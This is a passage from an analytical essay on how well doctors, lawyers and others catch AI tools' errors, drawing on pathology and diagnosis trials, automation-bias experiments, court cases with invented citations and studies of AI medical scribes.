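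*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less harm in a larger trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI model that classifies lung tissue from microscope slides. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the model's prediction and once without it, producing 5,264 pairs of readings. They were right 91.7% of the time with the model and 83.2% without it. All eight improved, with junior pathologists gaining the most, and they were also faster with the model.

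The pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 pairs and a right one to a wrong one in only 32. In 12 of the 32, they switched to a wrong diagnosis that the model displayed, which Guo and colleagues count as strict harm. In the other 20, they switched to a wrong diagnosis that the model hadn't displayed. People evidently change some correct answers between readings for reasons other than bad advice, so a few of the 12 might have happened anyway. The same is true of the 38 in the tumour-cell study, where an expert who estimated 26% one week could easily estimate 24% two weeks later.

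### Harm per case and harm per wrong prediction

Strict harm occurred in 0.2% of the readings in the PulmoFoundation trial. The rate is low partly because strict harm can occur only when the model is wrong, and it was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The table shows what the pathologists did in those 120.

| Final diagnosis when the model was wrong | Readings | Share of all readings | Share of wrong predictions |
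|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26 | 0.5% | 21.7% |
| The model's wrong answer, after being right unaided | 12 | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| The model's wrong answer, after being wrong unaided too | 81 | 1.5% | 67.5% |
| A different wrong answer | 1 | 0.02% | 0.8% |

Harm per case helps a hospital decide whether to use the tool at all. PulmoFoundation looks very good on this measure, since the gains outnumbered the losses by about 15 to one. It does poorly on harm per wrong prediction, which shows how well the pathologist works as a safeguard. The detection rate was about 22%, and the pathologists ended up with the model's wrong answer in 77.5% of the readings where the model was wrong. Harm per case was low mainly because the model was rarely wrong, rather than because the pathologists caught its errors.

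The distinction matters when a tool moves to a new hospital or a new task. Guo and colleagues also tested the model on predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, a task that wasn't part of the trial with pathologists. The model wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 new patients whose cancer hadn't spread. If a tool's error rate rose from 2.3% to 10% and the same share of wrong predictions misled its users, strict harm would rise from 0.2% of cases to 1%. A hospital that knew only the original figure couldn't foresee this increase.

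Even harm per wrong prediction can understate the tool's influence, because it includes readings in which the pathologist would have been wrong without the tool and had no correct diagnosis to abandon. The pathologist had been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 readings, and she gave up her correct answer for the model's wrong one in 12 of these, or at least 31%. The 7% in the tumour-cell study also understates the AI's influence, because Rosbach and colleagues divide by all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of them, for example, it would have misled the experts in 27% of those.

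In the 81 readings where the pathologist was wrong both times, the AI did no harm, since the diagnosis would have been wrong anyway, but the pathologist's review didn't protect the patient either. Unaided, the pathologists were right on at most a third of the readings in which the model failed, compared with 83% overall. The slides the model got wrong seem to have been hard for the pathologists too. Review helps most when the cases the tool gets wrong are easy for the reviewer, so hospitals shouldn't assume that a doctor who is right 83% of the time will catch 83% of a tool's errors.

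### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

Guo and colleagues emphasise how much the model improved the pathologists' accuracy, but by their figures, the pathologists who could see its predictions were right 91.7% of the time, while the predictions were right 97.7% of the time. The pathologists made more than 300 of their errors when the model had shown them the correct diagnosis. If they had accepted every prediction, they would have made 120 errors instead of more than 400.

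Other trials have found that doctors with AI do no better than AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The same group later ran a trial on how to manage patients' care, summarised in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026). Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they still didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

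Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), suspected that part of the problem was how physicians used the chatbot. They built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case separately from the physician, then listed where it and the physician agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 American physicians in the trial averaged 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% if they gave their own answer first, and 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from either group with AI, but that comparison used only 30 AI answers and could easily have missed a real gap of a few points.

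In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The physicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher still on these decisions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Such deference would raise scores when the AI is usually right and lower them when it is wrong. A physician who can't tell when the AI is wrong will accept some incorrect recommendations and reject some correct ones.

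Physicians' answers also influenced the AI's. When the physician answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the physician's answer. If an AI tool has already seen a physician's diagnosis, its agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

Doctors working with AI can in principle outperform both doctors alone and AI alone, by following the tool where it is strong and overruling it where it is weak. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the combination outperformed both the clinician and the AI alone less often than expected.

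Some people infer from such results that human review can make a good AI system worse. The PulmoFoundation figures are the best support for this, because the pathologists saw a specific prediction and decided whether to accept it. The 16-point gap in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues is weaker support than it appears, because the physicians could question a chatbot however they liked and nobody asked them to approve or correct a finished answer. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure whether they ignored good suggestions or never asked for them.

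### What written cases leave out

Defenders of human review reply that a written case, or vignette, leaves out much of what a doctor contributes. Everett and colleagues accept this. Their trial assumed that someone had already taken the patient's history, examined her and chosen the tests, and it didn't assess that work. The vignettes were based on real patients, but the details were already in tidy text, which may favour a language model. A score of 87% on such a case doesn't show that an AI system could have collected the facts itself.

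Participants also weren't responsible for real patients. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians received $100 or $199 for an hour's work, and a wrong diagnosis hurt nobody. A doctor who will have to explain a missed cancer to the patient's family might check a recommendation more carefully. But she might also be more tired and have less time, so it isn't clear whether doctors would catch more errors or fewer under realistic conditions.

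*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested PreA, a chatbot that supports patients' referral to specialists, in a randomized trial with real consultations. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a doctor's notes whether the doctor had PreA's help, and it did little better than chance, so the doctors apparently weren't just adopting what the chatbot wrote. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed an error, and the notes could also have been similar because the chatbot had little effect.

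Missing context explains less of the results with PulmoFoundation, because the pathologists and the model judged the same slides. But a pathologist at work might also know from the patient's records about an earlier cancer elsewhere, which would help to show whether a lung tumour had spread from it.

### What planted errors can't show

Researchers plant errors because real ones can be too rare to study. In the PulmoFoundation trial, the AI was wrong on only about 15 of 658 cases. Eight pathologists read each of those cases, which gave 120 readings with an AI error. If the AI had erred once in 200 cases, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 cases to find as many errors. At the trial's median of 76 seconds per case with AI, each pathologist would have spent over 60 hours reading them, and longer without AI.

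Planting errors solves this problem but makes them unrealistically common. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and in half the cases that the flawed-advice group saw in the Qazi trial. Participants who see several errors in an hour may become suspicious and start checking everything.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot. A trained radiologist is unlikely to miss a risk estimate that is off by 41 points. Even subtle planted errors differ from real ones in the kind of case they appear in, because researchers can put them in cases that most doctors would get right without AI. PulmoFoundation's own errors were concentrated in cases that the pathologists also found hard. Experiments with planted errors may therefore exaggerate both how many errors doctors catch and how often an AI error turns a correct diagnosis into a wrong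 one.

Participants also often know that the study is about AI. Everett and colleagues reminded physicians that the system could make mistakes and encouraged them to challenge it. One physician noticed that it had described a patient as having a fever when her temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. It is hard to know whether the physician would have checked that number at the end of a long shift.

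These distortions bias detection rates in different directions, so no simple correction can turn an experimental rate into a real one. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the finding that inexperienced readers follow wrong advice more often, are more trustworthy. Sánchez also warns that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect benefits but seldom large enough to detect harm, so a trial that finds little harm may have been too small to detect more. The experiments are also short. A pathologist who uses a tool for a few weeks has little time to become complacent or lose skills, and both could change how many errors she catches after a year.

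## Experiments on making users check better

In response to these results, a defender of user-dependent design can argue that people check harder when they have to answer for their mistakes, as the economic models of liability predict. Psychologists began testing this claim in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. More recently, researchers have also changed the tools themselves to see whether users catch more errors.

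### Holding people accountable

In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested people from two populations in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. Three of them, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, later found fewer errors among people they held accountable for accuracy. These results are the best experimental support for the claim that responsibility makes people check.

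Professional pilots of modern airliners responded differently in another simulator experiment, where imposing accountability on them had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison afterwards, so it can't show that the feeling caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable. Perhaps the imposed accountability did little because pilots already feel responsible for the plane. If so, a hospital probably wouldn't gain much by telling its doctors that they are responsible for their patients.

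The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they had expected but that never appeared. A reviewer may therefore sincerely but wrongly certify that she checked the evidence.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment in which requiring people to check had little effect. In the experiment, 144 students flew simulated flights alone or in pairs. A monitoring aid announced events and told them which button to press. Six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and six times it failed to announce an event. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

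| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Students heard that they could verify instructions | 3.84 | 64% |
| Students heard that they must verify them | 3.31 | 55% |
| Students also learned which errors people make with such aids and how to avoid them | 2.59 | 43% |

Only the group that learned about the errors did reliably better than the others. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference. None of the interventions reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding a co-pilot didn't help either, although the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A second doctor may add just as little if a hospital asks her to check a tool's output between her own patients.

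*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared a reminder of responsibility with a warning about errors. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played personnel managers who had to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard showed an AI's ratings of the applicants, which overrated two and underrated one for each job. One group learned how the AI had produced the ratings and that similar systems make errors, and was told to check all the relevant information. Another group read that EU data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. A control group received only basic instructions.

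On the first job, the participants with the warning opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group. Those with the reminder reported feeling more responsible, but they opened an average of 10.5 pages, which wasn't reliably more than the control group.

Neither instruction measurably improved the decisions. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could also easily have missed a small improvement. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, which suggests that checking helped. But those who received the warning rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs. A warning can apparently make people more confident in their review without making it more effective.

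Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability works when people have to answer for how they decide, not for how the decision turns out. This is plausible but doesn't fully explain their result, because they had told the responsibility group to expect questions about its reasoning. They also point out that people in experiments already expect to be evaluated. If so, every group felt somewhat accountable, and the experiment understates the effect of accountability on people who normally work unobserved.

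### Higher stakes and bonuses

Liability reminds people of their duty and also threatens them with a loss. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) varied what people stood to lose. Its 52 participants, recruited online, diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of imaginary creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again with AI recommendations, 12 of which were wrong. They didn't realise the pictures were repeated. For 24 participants, the disease was mild and the accuracy bonus was £1.50. For the other 28, the disease was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50 and they had to be more accurate to keep it.

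The people with more at stake took longer over each picture but were no more accurate, and they accepted more of the wrong recommendations, a small to medium effect. When people had made the right diagnosis on their own and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right diagnosis 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance. With low stakes, people were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when they took longer, but by Johnson's figures, extra time made practically no difference with high stakes.

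Johnson's explanation is that people who can't verify their own judgment may defer to the AI under pressure. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might do the same, especially if she thinks agreeing with the tool will be easier to defend. But the experiment was small, and the two groups rated their diagnoses as equally important, so the stakes may not have felt very different to them. The experiment is a reason to doubt that fear of a loss reliably improves checking, but it isn't good evidence that this fear makes checking worse.

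Payment also had no meaningful effect in a much larger experiment. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2026) recruited 2,784 Americans online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Half of them could win £0.75 by finishing in the top tenth for accuracy. That incentive was weak, averaging 7.5 pence per eligible person on top of £1.95 in basic pay, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a threat as large as a malpractice suit.

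Money may also have failed to help because some participants didn't understand the rules for counting emissions. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a swapped digit and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. Someone who doesn't understand the rules can't find such an error, however much she would earn for it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, a bonus can improve someone's intentions, but it can't give her epistemic access.

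### The effort of reporting an error

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type the correction flagged fewer of the AI's errors.

They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but this gain disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to disagree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

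Whether this does harm depends on the job. If a wrong rejection is as bad as a missed error, requiring a little effort to object may be useful because it discourages careless objections. But a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary second look at a scan. A hospital that judged its review process by overall accuracy could keep a form that lets more cancers through, because the form also reduces false alarms. The less often the tool is wrong, the more false alarms will dominate the accuracy figure.

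Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them. With the thyroid tool, the endocrinologist could press a button to show that she disagrees, and a colleague could then work out the right classification. Nobody has shown that doctors respond to a few seconds of typing as these online workers did, but a hospital could easily remove the extra step and test the effect.

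Participants' attitudes mattered more than their pay. People with a negative view of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Employers that choose their most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers may therefore catch fewer errors.

### Reminders, highlighting and withheld answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways of presenting a chatbot's advice. They recruited 400 people online to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then read the chatbot's advice and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

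A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw a reminder to verify at the end of every answer. A third saw highlighting on the words the chatbot was least certain about, and a fourth read an argument that supported an answer without stating it. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice conflicted with their first answer. The last two columns are estimates, calculated from these results, of how often people would choose correctly whether to follow the advice.

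| Version | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right choice if half the advice is wrong | Right choice if a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both made people reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more good advice, though this second effect could be due to chance. With a tool that is usually right, users would then do worse than if they had received ordinary advice. Measures that make people more sceptical of all advice therefore become less useful as models become more accurate.

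The reminder was the only version that made people significantly better at distinguishing good advice from bad, though not on the jars. None of the three versions made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right, so people who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer of their own. A reviewer needs to be able to work out the right answer as well as doubt the tool.

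The result still favours chatbot makers, who display similar reminders. But participants saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on such measures and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it cites, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice.

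Users' confidence is a poor substitute for a warning. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Many researchers recommend that users commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that it can't influence their first impression. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues did this, but people given ordinary advice still switched to the AI's wrong answer, or at least didn't keep their own, 56% of the time. Deciding first therefore isn't enough, though the experiment can't show how much it helps, because it had no comparison group that skipped this step.

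Deciding first can also reduce accuracy somewhat when the AI is good, and may have done so in the trial by Everett and colleagues. But it has two other advantages. It gives doctors practice at reading scans unaided, which would address Bainbridge's worry about fading skills. It also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before she saw the AI's answer, so a hospital can later count how often the tool led her away from a correct diagnosis. However, the hospital then has to pay doctors to read every scan unaided, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

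### Showing where to look

Makers often try to help users by having the AI explain its answer. Blanchard and colleagues find that an explanation alone can make people rely more on the answer, whether it is right or wrong. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies in the answer work better. The researchers suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

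Users have to look at the sources to benefit fully from them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people clicked on the sources only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 participants saw an AI system's verdict on whether a claim was true and had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. They could open the evidence in the same window with a click.

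Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when they also had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate. These results don't show how many errors participants caught. Still, a maker that wants users to check an answer has good reason to put the relevant passage beside it rather than behind a link.

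Users may also check better if they know what kinds of error to expect. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three areas. This fits Skitka's finding that students followed fewer wrong instructions only after learning about specific errors. For the thyroid tool, a notice saying that it often misses papillary carcinoma would probably help more than one saying that it can make mistakes.

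The follow-up to the Qazi trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a rating for each answer. It used much the same format, with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, except that every physician's six recommendations included three with serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three AI models built by different developers.

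The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher across all cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier Qazi trial, physicians given flawed advice scored 14 points lower across all cases, so the ratings may have undone about half of that drop. The comparison is rough because the Qazi trial used an older model and different physicians. If the whole gain from the ratings came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on those cases.

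This is the most encouraging result of these experiments, because it involved physicians and improved their decisions, not just how long they spent checking. But the score isn't a detection rate, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the ratings. A more important limitation is that the researchers planted the errors. Other models can probably detect a planted error more easily than one ChatGPT made itself, since models may find the same cases difficult. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may be less likely to catch it than if she had seen no rating.

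It is also unclear how much of the checking the physicians did in the trial, because three other models picked out the doubtful answers and the physicians then had to act on the warning. If a maker can identify doubtful answers this way, it could often withhold them or send them to a specialist. Safety engineers would prefer either option to a warning.

### Who can adopt these measures

| Measure | Effect in the experiments | Who can adopt it |
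|---|---|---|
| Training about specific errors | Share of wrong instructions caught rose from 36% to 57%, with no change in missed events | The employer, if the maker discloses where the tool fails |
| A rating for each answer, plus a benchmark score | Diagnostic scores rose by 7.6 points | The maker, or a hospital with technical staff |
| A reminder with every answer | Share of wrong advice rejected rose from 44% to 56% on one task; no clear benefit on the other | The maker |
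| Flagging an error without having to correct it | More errors flagged, but also more false alarms | The maker or the employer |
| Telling users that they are responsible or must verify | No reliable effect in the two experiments that tested it | Anyone who writes a contract or a policy |
| A bonus for accuracy | No meaningful effect when small, and possibly worse checking when larger | The employer |

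Users can adopt almost none of these measures on their own. They can form their own view before looking at the tool's answer, if the software allows it, and read about the tool's weaknesses, if the maker publishes them. The measures with the best evidence depend on the maker or the employer. The easiest measure is to tell users that they are responsible, as terms of use already do, but there is little evidence that this alone makes them catch more errors.

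Suppose a maker could have given users a cue that worked as well as Skitka's training but chose not to, so users miss 64 of every 100 errors instead of 43. The maker's choice accounts for 21 of the 64 missed errors, about a third, and it is hard to see why users should be held responsible for those. Users may still be to blame for some of the other 43, if an ordinary conscientious person would have caught them.

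Courts could find this hard to handle. A patient who has to prove that the cue would more likely than not have prevented her injury will lose, because it would have prevented only a third of such injuries. Every other patient in her position would lose too, and the maker would pay for none of the harm its choice caused. A regulator could require the cue in advance without establishing what happened in any single case.

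Makers can reasonably object that the evidence for any one measure is thin. Even a plausible measure, such as highlighting uncertain words, may make users of an accurate tool worse off. A company shouldn't have to adopt every measure that helped in one experiment with a few dozen people. But a company with many users could test a measure far more easily than academics can, by giving it to some users and not others and comparing how many errors each group catches. A duty to run such tests and publish the results is therefore easier to justify than a duty to adopt a particular measure. A maker that relies on users to catch its system's errors has little basis for calling the design safe if it has never measured whether they do.

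A good warning also changes how much we can fairly blame the user for failing to catch an error. A doctor who ignores a red light on a specific recommendation, despite having time to recheck it and authority to overrule it, is much more clearly to blame than one who misses the same error after only a general reminder.

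## What happens when these tools are in daily use

Outside experiments, people rarely know how many errors an AI tool made. If a lawyer deletes an invented case from her draft, nobody records the error, but if she files the draft with the case still in it and the judge notices, the error appears in a ruling. Records from daily use therefore contain many errors that users missed and few that they caught, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of errors users catch.

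Court records don't show what share of invented citations lawyers catch, because they leave out the ones removed before filing. If courts find 1,000 in a year, lawyers may have removed 99,000 others and caught 99%, or removed 500 and caught a third. The records also leave out any that judges missed. Steep argues in *Unlimited Liability* that a company can learn how well its AI systems perform only by continuously auditing their output, and that most companies don't do this.

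### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by late November. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

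He may well be right about the cause, since lawyers don't seem to be using AI any less. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But lawyers may also have become better at checking, and we can't separate the two explanations using the count alone. The latest figures could still rise as more decisions come to light.

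Most cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved a lawyer. People without legal training can check whether a case exists, and the Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for doing so. They will find it much harder to tell whether a real case supports their argument.

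Few of the lawyers received serious penalties. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries and a payment in 158, and the median payment was $3,000. The penalty often depends on what the lawyer did after someone noticed the errors. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000. They had cited at least six cases that ChatGPT made up and, when challenged, submitted opinions that it had also made up. In 2026 a federal appeals court fined another lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Because sanctions partly reflect how honest lawyers are once challenged, they are a poor guide to how carelessly lawyers check AI output.

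Courts sometimes consider whether a lawyer had a real chance to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware judge who found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third took responsibility for the brief but said he had received it at the last minute. He had role responsibility without much time to exercise it, and the judge seems to have taken that into account. The Alberta Court of Appeal was stricter with a lawyer whose outside contractor had drafted a document containing invented citations. It held that he "bears ultimate responsibility".

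Clients can lose more than their lawyers do when AI errors end up in court filings. In February 2026, a New York judge decided to enter judgment against a company because its lawyer kept filing false citations (Law360, *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*, 2026). New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

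#### A firm with good rules

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, had very strong written rules for using AI. In mandatory training, it warned its lawyers about hallucinations and told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently before sending work to a court. The firm also had an ordinary citation check that applied whether or not anyone had used AI.

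On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case that contained invented and misquoted authorities. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) describes the letter of apology that followed. Partner Andrew Dietderich told the judge that the firm's AI rules had not been followed and that a second check had also failed to catch the errors. He attached a list of dozens of corrections. The firm reviewed its other filings in the matter and found clerical mistakes but no further AI errors.

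It is fair to hold these lawyers responsible, because they had the training, authority and databases to look up the citations, even with less time than usual for an emergency motion. But the two checks were less independent than they seemed, because both relied on busy people working on the same urgent document. One case can't show how often the firm's rules had worked before.

Opposing lawyers found the errors. They have the skill to check a brief, and they gain if they find something wrong with it. This gives courts protection that most other users of AI don't have. It probably also explains why so much of the public evidence on AI errors comes from law.

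Lawyers still need to check the answers they get from AI tools made for legal work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The study came out in 2025, so current systems may do better.

### Medical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note that the doctor signs. No opposing party checks the patient's medical record for mistakes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe cut documentation time by about 30% per visit in one Dutch-speaking clinic and let doctors look at their patients instead of a keyboard. The same scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and once produced advice for a heart patient to continue chemotherapy.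 The doctors caught both errors. Published accounts of errors that users catch tend to be anecdotes like these.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic count. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts.

| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts | Share with a serious risk of harm if uncorrected |
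|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Made something up | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Included or misattributed something by accident | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Biased content or omission | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained a serious error. At that rate, the pilot produced about 400 such drafts in two months. The real number could be higher, because the physicians rated drafts of their own consultations, and errors they overlooked weren't counted.

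Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. They found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so even a careful reader could have left many notes alone. The variation between physicians is more worrying. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%, and their drafts are unlikely to have differed that much in quality.

Clinicians do correct the substance of AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 consultations and found that edits most often concerned orders for tests and procedures, symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses. Style edits were much rarer. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that some clinicians also use a scribe only for the parts of the note where they trust it. This is a sensible precaution that users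 are well placed to take.

The best evidence in favour of review comes from speech recognition, an older technology that types what the doctor dictates. *For the record*, a review of the research, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If reviewers did as well with AI scribes, they would catch nearly nine in ten of these errors. But a scribe's errors may be harder to catch, because an invented sentence can read well, whereas a misheard word often makes no sense in context. *For the record* also warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. Omissions were the most common problem in the Davis drafts.

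Checking also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. If she leaves it until the evening, she may also remember less about each visit than she did when she wrote her own notes. AHRQ points out that doctors who use scribes may recall fewer details of the patient, because people retain information better when they produce it themselves.

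#### How many notes contain errors

Published error rates for scribes vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the resulting 565 notes. Two models then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 33 of these errors and upheld 32.

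Some of the errors were alarming. Two of the AI scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician had said aloud that she would normally examine the patient but couldn't.

Fox and colleagues then changed the instructions for one of the reviewing models. It accepted 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. The share of sampled notes containing a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore can't compare two scribes by their published error rates unless the same people counted the errors in the same way. These rates are also for drafts, and don't measure how many errors remain after a doctor signs the note.

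A hospital could measure how often its clinicians catch serious errors in the drafts if it kept the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of consultations and paid an independent clinician to compare them. At the Davis rate, about 27 of 500 drafts would contain serious errors. That is enough to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 50%, but not from one of 80%.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) made a weaker recommendation, that AI scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. The purchasing agency agreed to look into whether this is feasible. The recommendation was a response to the province's tests of the 20 scribes it had approved for doctors. In simulated consultations, twelve recorded the wrong drug and nine made things up, according to Canadian Healthcare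 Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that these results apply to versions in use up to summer 2025.

A mandatory confirmation might remind some doctors to read the note, but it resembles the instructions that had no reliable effect in the experiments by Skitka and by Kupfer and colleagues. It also leaves a record that the doctor accepted the note, which would count against her if she missed an error. The auditor also recommended live demonstrations before the province buys AI systems, which could keep the worst scribes out of clinics.

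### Planted errors in police reports

The American company Axon sells police departments a similar tool, Draft One, which drafts reports from the audio recorded by an officer's body camera. Departments can choose a more demanding check than a tick box, in which the software inserts deliberate errors into a draft to catch officers who don't read it.

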